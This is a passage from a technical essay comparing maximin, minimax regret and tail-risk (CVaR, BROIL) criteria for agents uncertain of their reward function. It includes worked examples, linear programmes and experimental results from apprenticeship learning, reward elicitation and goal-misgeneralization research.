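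The adversary's weights are called the least favourable prior. The maximin mixture maximizes average reward under this prior, so a worst-case planner also maximizes an average. But A, B and every other mixture of them do equally well under the same prior, and only the maximin mixture guarantees 3.75. An agent that computed the prior and then took any optimal policy for it could end up with A, which guarantees no reward.

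### The linear programme

With many states, an agent could in principle list all deterministic policies and solve the same game, but their number grows exponentially with the number of states. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, avoid the list by working with occupancies. For a finite uncertainty set r₁, …, r_k, and without an expert to compare with, the problem is:

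maximize G, subject to

- G ≤ Σ u(s, a) rᵢ(s, a), summed over all states and actions, for each candidate rᵢ
- Σ u(s, a), summed over actions, = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′), summed over all s′ and a′, for each state s
- u(s, a) ≥ 0 for each state and action

G is the guarantee, and the first line keeps it at or below the return under every candidate. In the second line, p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the equation requires the discounted visits to a state to equal the visits that start there plus those that arrive from elsewhere. Every solution of these flow equations is the occupancy measure of some policy. In the running example, the programme gives u(A) = 0.375, u(B) = 0.625, u(C) = 0 and G = 3.75.

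Each new candidate adds one constraint. Weighted averages of candidates add none, because return is linear in the reward function, so a policy's return under an average is at least its lowest return under the candidates averaged. Syed and colleagues also show that an agent never has to choose a whole policy at random at the start and stick to it. For any mixture of policies, a single policy that randomizes in each state has the mixture's average occupancies, and therefore the same return as the mixture under every reward function.

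### Learning from an expert as a game

In apprenticeship learning, an agent watches an expert and tries to do at least as well, without knowing the reward function. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed, and finds a policy that accumulates about as much of each feature as the expert does. The policy's return is then close to the expert's under any weights. This is reassuring when the expert is good, but the algorithm would copy a bad expert just as closely.

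In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, replaced matching with a worst-case comparison. They assume that the unknown weights are non-negative and sum to one, so that more of any feature is never bad. The agent maximizes its lead over the expert under the least favourable weights:

v* = max over mixed policies, min over weights, of (agent's return − expert's return).

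This lead can't be negative. For any fixed weights, some deterministic policy is optimal and so does at least as well as the expert. By the minimax theorem, an agent that commits to a mixed policy before the adversary picks the weights can also guarantee that it does at least as well as the expert.

The game is too large to write down, so Syed and Schapire solve it with multiplicative weights, a method by Freund and Schapire:

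1. Estimate the expert's discounted total of each feature from the demonstrations, and give every feature a weight of 1.
2. Rescale the weights so that they sum to one, and find the best policy for the resulting reward function. This is an ordinary planning problem.
3. Compute this policy's discounted total of each feature.
4. Multiply each feature's weight by β^g, where g runs from 0 to 1 and is larger the further the policy is ahead of the expert on that feature. With k features and T rounds, β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)).
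5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until T rounds are complete, then return a mixed policy that picks one of the T policies at random, with equal probabilities, and follows it throughout.

Features on which the latest policy did badly gain relative weight, so the next policy is chosen with more emphasis on them. In the running example, with R1 and R2 as the two features and no expert, this process leads to the right mixture. At equal weights A is the best policy, and because A does well under R1, the weight of R1 falls. Once it drops below 0.375, B becomes the best policy and the weight of R1 starts to rise again. On a logarithmic scale, each round of A moves the ratio of the weights 10 units towards R2, and each round of B moves it 6 units back. The ratio therefore stays near the threshold only if the agent plays A in about three rounds out of eight, a share of 0.375.

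With enough demonstrations and rounds, the mixed policy's return is, with high probability, at least the expert's return plus v*, minus a small error ε. The number of rounds needed grows with ln k, compared with k ln k for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, so going from 100 features to 200 adds only about 15 per cent to the rounds. Syed and Schapire remark that at least one of the T policies must meet the guarantee by itself, but this is of limited help because which policy it is depends on the true weights. In the running example, A would meet it under R1 and B under R2.

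The algorithm was tested on a simulated car on a three-lane highway, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove as fast as possible and didn't care about collisions. Another drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Expert | Policy | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Expert, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
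| Fast | Syed and Schapire's algorithm | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad | Expert, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad | Syed and Schapire's algorithm | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Syed and Schapire's algorithm | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The agent evidently learned nothing from the bad expert, since the results are the same without any expert. The improvement comes from the features, which already encode that speed is good and crashes are bad. Syed and Schapire point out that someone unsure whether a feature is good or bad should include both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces v* to zero, and the algorithm goes back to imitating the expert.

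They also describe the policy learned without an expert as the best one for the worst-case reward function, but by their own numbers it is only one of several. A car that never crashes or leaves the road scores 1/2 per step on each of those two features, and even the slowest speed scores 1/2. The worst case is therefore the same at any speed, and maximin gives no reason to prefer medium to slow. Nobody can drive faster than the fast expert, so v* is zero there, and the theorem guarantees only that the agent will do no worse than the expert, not that it will have the lower collision rate it achieved.

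How an algorithm breaks such ties can matter a great deal. In their 2008 paper, Syed and colleagues compared the linear programme with the multiplicative-weights algorithm in a similar simulator. Each of their experts was already the best possible on one feature, so v* was again zero. With the fast expert, the linear programme's policy earned an average of 8.84 over 10,000 random choices of the true weights, while the multiplicative-weights policy earned 9.83 and the expert earned 8.25. The pattern was the same with the other two experts. A likely reason is that multiplicative weights never fall to exactly zero, so every policy in the mixture is optimal for a reward function that gives each feature some value. Such a policy can't be improved on one feature without losing on another. The linear programme was much faster, though, taking about 10 minutes on a grid of 256 by 256 states, compared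 with about 24 for the quickest version of the multiplicative-weights algorithm.

### What caution costs

The most common objection to maximin is that it makes agents far too cautious. Brown and colleagues mention a robot that avoids an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it could be lava, and an autonomous car that never merges onto a busy highway. In the running example, the maximin mixture averages 3.75 where A averages 7. If further evidence raised the probability of R1 to 0.99, A would average 9.9. Maximin would still choose the mixture, which would still average 3.75, because it ignores how probable R2 is as long as R2 stays in the uncertainty set.

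One remedy is to shrink the set. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's version of the rule, the agent can keep every candidate and narrow its range of priors instead. If it is confident that R1 has a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, A's average is at least 5, and the agent takes A. It also takes A for any other range entirely above 0.375. But if the range includes 0.375, the agent chooses the same mixture as it would with no information about the probability, so narrowing the range from 0–1 to 0.3–0.9 has no effect. The agent's caution therefore depends on exactly where someone sets the limits of the range.

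Another remedy is to measure reward against a baseline, as Syed and Schapire do with the expert. Brown and colleagues cite evidence from reinforcement learning that this works better when a good baseline policy is available. In *Mistake Aversion and a Theory of Robust Decision Making*, Savochkin develops a related procedure in which the agent keeps only the options that guarantee a certain level of utility relative to a default under every plausible prior.

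Measured against C, the maximin mixture gains 0.75 under both candidates, so an agent whose default is C would switch to it. An agent whose default is B would stay with B, because every alternative earns less under R2. In general, an agent using this rule can guarantee an improvement only if some policy beats the baseline under every candidate. The resulting policy is therefore about as cautious as the baseline. With the fast expert, the car kept driving fast and crashed once every two seconds, because the algorithm had to allow for the possibility that only speed mattered. Without an expert, the same algorithm avoided crashes altogether.

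This makes the right choice depend on what the agent is already doing, which looks inconsistent. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) defends dependence on context more generally. He argues that a rational agent facing ambiguity seeks robustness rather than trying to avoid the ambiguity, and that robust choices may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

### Constants that change no preference

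Adding a constant to every reward under one candidate can change the maximin choice but not the expected-reward choice, and choice data often don't determine that constant. If we add 5 to every reward under R2, A is worth 5 there and B is worth 11. A mixture that picks A with probability q then has the same expected reward under both candidates when 10q = 11 − 6q, so the maximin probability of A rises from 0.375 to 0.6875. Among the single options, A replaces C as the one with the highest worst-case reward.

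Adding a constant c gives q = (6 + c)/16 for any c between −6 and 10. The agent always takes B when c = −6 and always takes A when c = 10, so the choice of constant can make any mixture of A and B the safest policy. The least favourable prior doesn't change, because A and B still tie when R1 has a probability of 0.375.

A maximin agent also responds to the scale of a candidate, but in the opposite direction from an averager. Multiplying the rewards under R2 by 4 made an averager switch from A to B, but it leads a maximin agent to raise the probability of A to about 0.71, because B is now so valuable under R2 that a smaller chance of choosing it is enough.

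John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) uses axioms to study rules for choosing under ignorance, and Maskin's *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (1979) restates his results. Suppose that a rule ranks options consistently, treats the candidates symmetrically, and never picks an option that is worse than another under every candidate. If adding a constant to all rewards under one candidate also never changes the rule's choices, the rule must be equal-weight averaging. A rule that is unaffected by such constants and also protects against the worst case must therefore violate one of the other conditions.

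One way to do this is to use a baseline. Subtracting the baseline's return under each candidate cancels any constant added to that candidate's returns, so Syed and Schapire's agent would behave the same wherever the zero points were set, but its choices depend on the baseline. The other defence is that levels are comparable when every candidate estimates the same measurable quantity. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, like Savage's, assumes that levels are comparable, since its certainty independence axiom refers to acts that are equally good in every state. C seems to be such an act because it is worth 3 under both candidates, but adding 5 to one candidate's returns makes it worth 3 under one and 8 under the other.

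### Pessimism in preference-based training

In current preference-based training, pessimism usually takes a milder form, such as the penalties and low estimates that *RewardUQ* reviews. Even the strictest version, which gives each answer the lowest score that any model assigns to it, differs from the maximin criterion for policies. Under that version, A and B score 0 each and C scores 3, so training would favour C, and the mixture with a guarantee of 3.75 would score 0. Scoring each answer this way amounts to assuming that the adversary sees the answer before picking the reward function. It is at least as cautious as maximin, because the average of the lowest scores can never exceed the lowest of the average scores, and it removes the reason to randomize.

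When the candidates stand for different users, maximin becomes a principle of fairness. Maskin treats each possible state of the world as a person, so maximin ranks options by how the worst-off person fares. If 70 per cent of users have R1 and 30 per cent have R2, the maximin mixture gives every user an expected reward of 3.75. That is 6.25 less than always choosing A would give each user in the majority, and 3.75 more than it would give each user in the minority. The mixture would be the same if only one user in a thousand had R2, because it doesn't depend on the shares.

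## The case for a middle course by limiting regret or weighing the bad tail

Under maximin, a policy looks bad if it earns little in its worst case, even when no alternative would have earned much there either. The minimax regret criterion corrects for this by judging each policy on its regret, instead of its return, under each candidate reward function. The agent picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Leonard Savage described the rule in 1951. Regan and Boutilier (2012) remark that he suggested it without endorsing it, in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2009.

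In the running example, the best attainable reward is 10 under R1 and 6 under R2, which gives these regrets:

| Choice | Regret under R1 | Regret under R2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| A with probability 0.625, otherwise B | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

An agent that must commit to one option takes A, because its regret could exceed 6 with either B or C but not with A. If it may randomize and takes A with probability q and B otherwise, its expected regret is 10(1 − q) under R1 and 6q under R2. These are equal at q = 0.625, which limits the expected regret to 3.75. The maximin mixture takes A with a probability of only 0.375. Its guaranteed expected reward is also 3.75, but it equals the regret limit only because of the zeros in the example. The regret-limiting agent takes A more often because taking B under R1 gives a regret of 10,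 while taking A under R2 gives a regret of 6. Its mixture has an expected reward of 5.05 under the posterior, between 3.75 for the maximin mixture and 7 for always taking A.

Regan and Boutilier value the rule because it guarantees that, whichever reward function in the uncertainty set is correct, no other policy would have an expected reward more than 3.75 higher.

The same rule appears in the study of medical and social programmes. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) considers a treatment whose effect lies in a known interval. The minimax regret policy treats everyone if the whole interval is above zero and no one if it is all below. If the interval contains zero, the policy randomizes, but a planner who isn't allowed to randomize treats when the interval's two ends add up to more than zero. In the running example, taking A instead of B gains 10 or loses 6, and 10 − 6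 is positive, so an agent that isn't allowed to randomize takes A.

Minimax regret shares maximin's weakness of ignoring probabilities. If evidence raised the probability of R1 to 0.99, the agent would still take B three times in eight.

### Zero points, units and unused options

Adding 5 to every reward under R2 raises the best attainable reward from 6 to 11, but no regret changes because every option gains the same 5. This gives limiting regret a considerable advantage over maximin, since choice data often don't determine such constants.

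The choice that minimizes the largest regret still depends on the units of each reward function. Multiplying the rewards under R2 by 4 raises A's largest regret to 24, and the best mixture then gives A a probability of 0.29. The same change led a maximin agent to take A more often. An agent that must commit to one option is even more sensitive to units. Multiplying those rewards by only 1.2 raises A's largest regret to 7.2 and leaves C's at 7, so the agent switches from A to C.

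A regret agent also responds to candidate reward functions that give one option a very high value, which a maximin agent can ignore. If someone adds a third candidate under which B is worth 1,000 and the other options nothing, the maximin mixture stays the same, because B's worst case is still R1. But choosing A could now mean a regret of 1,000, so the regret agent takes B about 99 per cent of the time. Whoever draws up the uncertainty set therefore has to be as careful about implausibly high rewards as about implausibly low ones.

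The best-known objection to minimizing the largest regret is that adding an option the agent won't take can change its choice. Let E be a new option worth −20 under R1 and 12 under R2. The best attainable reward under R2 rises from 6 to 12, which adds 6 to every other option's regret there. The largest regrets become 12 for A, 10 for B, 9 for C and 30 for E, so an agent that took A before now takes C. If the agent can randomize, its probability of choosing A drops from 0.625 to 0.25, and it still never chooses E.

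Defenders of the rule can answer that E is informative because it shows how much an agent could have had under R2. This is hard to accept as a reason for preferring C to A, since neither the two options nor the candidates have changed. By Milnor's result, though, any rule that is unaffected by added constants, other than equal-weight averaging, must violate another of his conditions. Minimax regret violates the one that requires a consistent ranking of options. For a robot, adding one action it will never use could therefore change what it does everywhere else.

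### Computing minimax regret

With a short list of candidates, the calculation is easy. For each candidate rᵢ, one solves an ordinary planning problem to find the best attainable return Vᵢ. One then solves a linear programme over occupancies:

minimize δ, subject to δ ≥ Vᵢ − Σ u(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) for each candidate rᵢ,

along with the flow equations from the maximin programme.

Regan and Boutilier study a harder case, in which the designer knows only an upper and a lower limit for each reward. With 10 states and 5 actions there are 50 such intervals, so the uncertainty set is a box with 2⁵⁰ corners, about a quadrillion. Maximin is still easy to compute on a box. Occupancies are never negative, so every policy does worst when all rewards are at their lower limits, and the agent can solve one ordinary planning problem with those rewards. Grand-Clément (2026) shows in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*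 that maximin policies can be computed efficiently for any set of reward functions defined by linear constraints.

Regret is harder to compute because the adversary picks both a reward function and a rival policy to compare with the agent's. If the rival is fixed, the worst rewards are easy to find. Each reward takes its upper limit where the rival's occupancy is higher than the agent's, and its lower limit where the rival's occupancy is lower. If the rewards are fixed, finding the best rival is an ordinary planning problem. But each choice depends on the other, so the adversary can reach a pair where changing either one alone wouldn't increase regret, even though regret is still far below its maximum. Xu and Mannor (2009) proved that computing a minimax regret policy is NP-hard, so researchers don't expect to find a method that is fast on every large problem.

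A short list of candidates doesn't always help. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, allow the candidates to differ in their transition probabilities as well as their rewards, and require a deterministic policy. They prove that the problem is then NP-hard even for a finite list. (They also let the agent prepare several policies and pick one once the right model is known, and the largest fall in regret came from adding a second policy.)

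Regan and Boutilier avoid listing the corners by constraint generation:

1. Keep a short list of reward functions, each with the return of its best policy. The list can start empty.
2. Find the policy with the smallest largest regret against the functions on the list. This is a linear programme, and its value can't exceed the true minimax regret, because the adversary has fewer choices than it should.
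3. Find the reward function in the whole set under which this policy has the most regret. This regret can't be less than the true minimax regret.
4. If the two values agree, stop. Otherwise add the new function to the list and go back to step 2.

In the running example, when the list contains only R1, the procedure chooses A, with an apparent regret of 0. Step 3 shows that A has a regret of 6 under R2, so the procedure adds R2 to the list. The next policy is the mixture with q = 0.625. Its regret is 3.75 both on the list and in the whole set, so the procedure stops.

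Step 3 takes most of the time. It has a yes-or-no variable for whether the rival takes each action in each state. On random problems with five actions, the exact computation was feasible only for small numbers of states, so Regan and Boutilier also tried an approximation that lets those variables take values between 0 and 1. Its average error in minimax regret was well under 10 per cent and did not grow with the size of the problem. The gap between the two bounds also shrank quickly in the first few rounds, so an agent that stops early still has a usable policy and a limit on how bad that policy can be.

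### Asking only the questions that matter

This work mainly aimed to decide what to ask a person. Regan and Boutilier ask whether the reward for a given action in a given state is at least b, where b is the midpoint of the current interval, so either answer halves the interval. People find it hard to put numbers on rewards, but one can recast the question as a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble, which also sets the unit of reward.

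One strategy is to ask about the reward with the widest interval. Another is to multiply each interval's width by how often the agent's policy, or the adversary's rival policy, visits that state and action, and ask about the reward with the largest product. Asking about a reward that neither policy ever collects can't reduce the current regret, however uncertain that reward is.

On 20 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, the second strategy brought the minimax regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or less than two for each of the 50 rewards. The policy was already near-optimal after fewer than 50, and the remaining questions proved it. The total width of the intervals had fallen only to 67.8 per cent of its original value. Always asking about the widest interval reduced the total width to 15.6 per cent but lowered regret more slowly. An agent can therefore know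 that its policy is optimal while knowing rather little about the reward function.

A second test used a computer system that allocates three units of resource between two servers as demand changes. The system had 90 states and 10 actions, so 900 rewards. Regret fell to almost zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12 per cent of the rewards. When a maximin policy guided the questions instead, they covered just over 68 per cent.

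The regret policies lost much less reward under the true function than the maximin policies did. After the first few questions, they even had better worst cases, which are what maximin optimizes, because the regret-guided questions were more informative. When the uncertainty set is a box, with a separate interval for each reward, a "no" lowers an interval's upper limit. A maximin agent uses only the lower limits, so half of the possible answers can't change its policy. The problems were all small, though, and the simulated people answered without error.

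### Regret as a training objective

Researchers have also recently used minimax regret to train agents whose designers know the right reward function. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that competently pursue the wrong goal in new situations. In one task, a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner. Going to the corner earns almost as much reward in training as going to the cheese, so the mouse may learn to do either.

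Their first theorem concerns training for the highest average return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy within ε of the best average. If at most a share ε of the training mazes separate the two goals, a policy that always heads for the corner can meet this standard. If such mazes make up a share β after training, and heading for the corner can lower the return by more than C in each, the policy's average return can then fall more than βC below the best.

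The second theorem covers policies whose largest regret over all mazes is within ε of the minimum. Because the policy sees the whole maze, one policy can be optimal in every maze, so the minimum is zero. Any policy the theorem covers is therefore within ε of the best average return on every distribution of mazes. A mouse that ignores cheese outside the corner has a large regret in some maze, however rare that maze was in training. If an agent sees only part of its surroundings, the guarantee is weaker by the amount of regret that no policy can avoid.

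Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds. Ordinary training drew mazes at fixed frequencies, while the regret-based methods stored mazes in which the agent's regret was high and trained the agent on them. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, the agent learned the wrong goal under ordinary training unless about 10 per cent of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere, but it learned the right goal under every regret-based method when 1 per cent did. The strongest method, which also edited the stored mazes and calculated the best attainable return exactly, succeeded in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

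The best attainable return can rarely be calculated exactly. When the same method had to estimate this return from the agent's past successes, it did worse than ordinary training in a task where the agent collects keys to open chests. High returns were so rare in this task that the agent's past returns were a poor guide to the best it could have achieved.

Regret still has an advantage over maximin in this setting. An adversary that minimizes the agent's return can choose mazes where the cheese can't be reached, and the agent learns nothing from them. An adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by choosing these mazes, because every policy has zero regret in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that maximin training can produce the wrong goal when no policy can earn much reward in some situations.

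These results don't transfer directly to an agent that is unsure of its reward function, because they depend on a reward signal that correctly favours the cheese in the rare mazes. A designer who hasn't decided whether cheese or corners matter can't resolve that by choosing different mazes.

### Percentiles and the average of the tail

Another way to soften maximin is to use the posterior to protect against only the bad cases that are probable enough. A percentile criterion judges a policy by the return it reaches or exceeds with a chosen probability α, often 0.95. In finance this figure is called value at risk. Regan and Boutilier mention that Delage and Mannor used the criterion for uncertain rewards, and describe it as somewhat less pessimistic than maximin.

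Its weakness is that it ignores everything beyond the percentile. In the running example with α = 0.65, the agent may disregard R2 because its probability is only 0.3. A then scores 10, and would still score 10 if it were worth −1,000 under R2. With α = 0.75, both candidates count in full and the agent returns to the maximin mixture.

The criterion can also penalize hedging. Suppose three candidate reward functions are equally likely, and X is worth −10, 1 and 1 under them, while Y is worth 1, −10 and 1. With α = 0.6, X and Y both score 1. An even mixture of them has expected rewards of −4.5, −4.5 and 1, so it scores −4.5, even though its worst case is −4.5 rather than −10. A search therefore won't always find good policies between two good ones. Brown and colleagues note that optimizing a percentile is NP-hard.

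They use conditional value at risk instead, which is the average return over the worst 1 − α of the posterior. For the worst 40 per cent, X and Y score about −8.2 each and their mixture scores −4.5, so this measure favours the hedge. It also depends on how bad the bad cases are. With a finite list of candidates, the cut-off can fall in the middle of one of them, so Brown and colleagues use a formula that works for any distribution:

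CVaR = max over σ of { σ − E[max(0, σ − return)] / (1 − α) }

Here σ is a threshold, and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. If the tail is the worst half of the posterior, it contains all of R2's probability (0.3) and 0.2 from R1, so A's average there is (0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 10) / 0.5 = 4. The formula gives the same answer at σ = 10, where the average shortfall is 3 and 10 − 3/0.5 = 4.

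### A weighted sum of the mean and the tail

Protecting only the tail can still lead to the overcaution for which Brown and colleagues criticize maximin. Their method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), therefore adopts the soft-robust criterion:

maximize λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × CVaR

With λ = 1 this is the expected-reward criterion, and with λ = 0 only the tail counts. For sampled reward functions r₁, …, r_N with probabilities p₁, …, p_N, the best policy is the solution of a linear programme:

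maximize λ Σ pᵢ vᵢ + (1 − λ) [ σ − Σ pᵢ zᵢ / (1 − α) ], subject to

- vᵢ = Σ u(s, a) rᵢ(s, a), the policy's return under rᵢ
- zᵢ ≥ σ − vᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0, so that zᵢ is the shortfall below σ
- the same flow equations as before

Brown and colleagues report that a laptop can solve problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds.

In the running example, let the tail be the worst 30 per cent. If the agent takes A with probability q of at least 0.375, it does no better under R2 than under R1, so R2 makes up the whole tail. The average return is then 1.8 + 5.2q and the tail average is 6(1 − q), so the objective changes with q at a rate of 5.2λ − 6(1 − λ). This rate is negative when λ is below about 0.54, and the agent then follows the maximin mixture. When λ is above that value, the rate is positive and the agent always takes A.

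The soft-robust criterion is thus less of a compromise here than its formula suggests. The tail term acts like a higher probability for the bad candidate. As long as R2 is the bad case, the agent maximizes an average that gives R1 a weight of 0.7λ, and A is best whenever that weight exceeds 0.375, the same threshold as for an agent that simply averages. With many candidates, the bad cases change as the policy changes, so there are more steps between the two extremes.

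Xu and Mannor proposed minimising a weighted sum of the mean and variance of regret, which changes the agent's choice gradually as the weights change. In the running example, the minimax regret mixture has the same regret under both candidates, so its variance is zero. As the weight on the mean rises, the agent takes A more often, about 82 per cent of the time at a weight of 0.8 and always from about 0.89. However, variance is in squared units, so rescaling all the rewards would change these weights.

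Unlike maximin, the tail average changes with the evidence. If the probability of R1 rose above about 0.81, R2 would make up so little of the worst 30 per cent that the agent would take A even with λ = 0. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) makes the similar point that when an agent is unsure how its environment works, the risk comes from limited data and diminishes as more data arrive.

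Like maximin, the tail average depends on where each reward function's zero is set. If we add 10 to every reward under R2, the agent takes A for any λ. A second version of BROIL avoids this as Syed and Schapire's algorithm does, by subtracting an expert's return from the agent's.

### What BROIL did in two small worlds

Brown and colleagues first returned to the factory with ageing machines, where the policy that is best on average never replaces a part. They defined the tail as the worst 1 per cent, or 20, of their 2,000 sampled reward functions. With λ = 0, the agent always replaced parts in the last stage of ageing and sometimes in the second and third. Intermediate values of λ produced intermediate replacement rates, and the agent gave up a little average return for a large improvement in the tail. However, when costs have long tails, an average over 20 samples is a rough estimate of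 the worst 1 per cent of outcomes.

The second world was a grid of white and red cells with an exit in the bottom right corner. A single demonstration suggested that white is better than red, but gave no information about how much better, or about what to do in the top right. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and set the tail at the worst 5 per cent. With λ = 1, the agent took a shortcut through red cells. The version that measures return against the demonstrator avoided red completely with λ = 0 and took the shortcut at higher values of λ.

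The version that measures plain return took a shortcut through one red cell even with λ = 0. Under some of the sampled reward functions, white cells carry a penalty and red cells only a slightly larger one, so a long detour over white cells gives a very low return. Whether a cautious agent avoids the unfamiliar cells therefore depends on whether it guards against low reward or against doing worse than its teacher.

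BROIL beat two earlier methods on both the average and the tail. One was the linear programme by Syed and colleagues, which stayed off red but often took a long time to leave because it tried to match the expert's visits so exactly. Brown and colleagues judged every policy by the same posterior that BROIL had optimized against, which gave BROIL an advantage. The comparison therefore shows that BROIL works as intended, but doesn't test whether the posterior was any good.

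### Scaling up with policy gradients

The linear programme needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, remove both requirements with a method called PG-BROIL. A policy gradient method improves a policy by trial and error, making actions more likely if they led to high returns. PG-BROIL does this with many reward functions at once:

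1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Score the same recordings under each of the N reward functions, which gives an estimate of the policy's return vᵢ under each.
3. Find the threshold σ. The objective is made of straight pieces that meet at the values vᵢ, so it is enough to check those N values.
4. Update the policy, giving reward function i a weight of pᵢλ if vᵢ is above σ, and pᵢ[λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α)] otherwise.

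With λ = 0.5 and a tail of 5 per cent, a reward function in the tail counts 21 times as much as an equally probable one outside it. The extra scoring takes computing time but needs no further experience in the environment.

One test had a robot travel to a goal past a grey area of unknown value. The value was 40 or 50 with a total probability of 0.7, zero with probability 0.2, and −40 or −500 with probability 0.05 each. These values follow the paper's text, because its printed formula has the opposite sign. The average is 5, but the worst tenth averages −270. With high λ the robot drove straight through, and with low λ it took a longer path that almost entirely avoided the area. With λ = 0, training became unstable and the policy did worse than the one for λ = 0.2 on both the average and the tail. Javed and colleagues suspect that the abrupt change in weight at σ is the cause, but a smoother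 measure of risk gave similar results.

They then inferred posteriors from a few human comparisons between demonstrations and compared PG-BROIL with five other methods. Some imitate the demonstrations directly, one uses the most probable reward function, and one uses the posterior mean.

| Task and measure | λ | PG-BROIL | Best result from any other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting rubbish: pieces collected | 0.8 | 8.4 | 3.4 |
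| Collecting rubbish: steps in a forbidden area | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Robot arm: steps at the target | 0.15 | 102.0 | 94.5 |
| Robot arm: steps in an unfamiliar region | 0.15 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Atari Boxing: hits scored minus hits taken | 0.3 | 23.9 | 1.7 |

PG-BROIL is most usefully compared with maximising the posterior mean, because both start from the same posterior. No demonstration had shown the robot arm in the unfamiliar region, so the posterior for the region's value ranged from −1 to 1 and happened to have a positive mean. The agent that maximised the mean spent 13.5 steps there, while PG-BROIL spent 1.7. But Javed and colleagues counted time in the region as a fault, so the test favours caution by design. If the region had been valuable, the agent maximising the mean would have been right to enter it.

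In the rubbish task, the averaging agent collected only 1.6 pieces. Under the mean reward function, staying in the white area earned about as much as picking up a piece of rubbish, so the agent had little incentive to do more than stay there. Many of the sampled functions gave white a negative value, and idling scores badly when the tail includes them. But an agent could have earned both rewards by collecting rubbish inside the white area, so part of PG-BROIL's lead may come from easier training. The results are also noisy. Each robot-arm and boxing figure comes from three training runs, and the standard deviation for steps at the target is about 60.

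In language-model training, even the sign of the correction for uncertainty isn't settled. Penalties for disagreement between reward models are more common, but one Bayesian derivation in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) gives uncertain answers a bonus.

### Who sets the tail and the weight?

The obvious objection to the soft-robust criterion is that its two settings can determine the answer, and the evidence doesn't fix them. In the running example, widening the tail from 30 to 40 per cent lowers the λ at which the agent switches to A, from 0.54 to 0.28. If the tail is wider than 48 per cent, the agent takes A even with λ = 0. But narrowing the tail from 30 to 1 per cent makes no difference.

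The experiments strengthen this objection. For the rubbish and boxing tasks, Javed and colleagues report results for the best λ, 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. They could identify these values because they could measure performance on the real task, which an agent that doesn't know its reward function can't do. The table therefore shows what the method can achieve with a well-chosen λ, and a user who has to choose λ in advance may do worse.

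Brown and colleagues answer that the user should choose the settings, because the right amount of caution depends on the application. An autonomous car should treat an unknown object as a hazard, but it matters little if a vacuum cleaner misjudges an unknown floor pattern. They present λ as the user's tolerance for risk and BROIL as a way to compute a family of policies for the user to choose from.

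In practice, letting someone choose between policies is better than asking them for two abstract numbers. In the grid world, Brown and colleagues plotted each distinct policy once, with a sample λ that produces it, so a user could compare a few routes to the exit. In the running example, a user who accepts the 30 per cent tail only has to choose between the maximin mixture, which averages 3.75 with a worst case of 3.75, and A, which averages 7 with a worst case of 0.

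The answer is less satisfying from Savage's point of view. If the rewards are true utilities, they already include the user's dislike of disasters, so a tail term would count it twice. If they aren't, the user has to judge how bad a return of −270 is without knowing what the number measures. Brown and colleagues themselves warn that people can set or interpret these trade-offs wrongly, and that financial firms with similar risk measures still sometimes fail.

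## The case for offering a set and choosing later

Brown and colleagues let a user choose among policies that the agent has computed. If someone will choose later, the agent can plan for that by looking for the best set of options to offer instead of the best single option.

### Choosing a menu before knowing one's taste

Economists first studied this for people who leave a choice to their future selves. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers someone who chooses a menu now and one item from it later. For example, a person booking a restaurant for next week who knows they will want fish would find a fish restaurant just as good as one that also serves meat. But if they don't know which they will want, they may strictly prefer the restaurant that serves both to either a fish restaurant or a steakhouse.

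Kreps assumes that the person has a complete and transitive ranking of all the menus one can make from a finite list of items, and adds two conditions:

- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it.
- If adding certain items to a menu doesn't improve it, then adding those items to a larger menu that contains it doesn't improve the larger menu either.

*Closure operators* (2022) calls these conditions desire for flexibility and ordinal submodularity. A ranking satisfies them exactly when there is a finite list of tastes, each with its own utility function U, such that the person ranks every menu M by

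V(M) = Σ max U(x, s), where the maximum is over the items x in M and the sum is over the tastes s.

The person acts as if one of these tastes will turn out to be theirs and they will then pick the best item for it. The second condition follows from the formula because an item that isn't strictly the best in M under any taste can't be strictly the best in a larger menu. The converse, that the conditions imply the formula, is more surprising because Kreps obtains the list of tastes from the ranking alone, whereas Savage's theorem starts from a given list of states.

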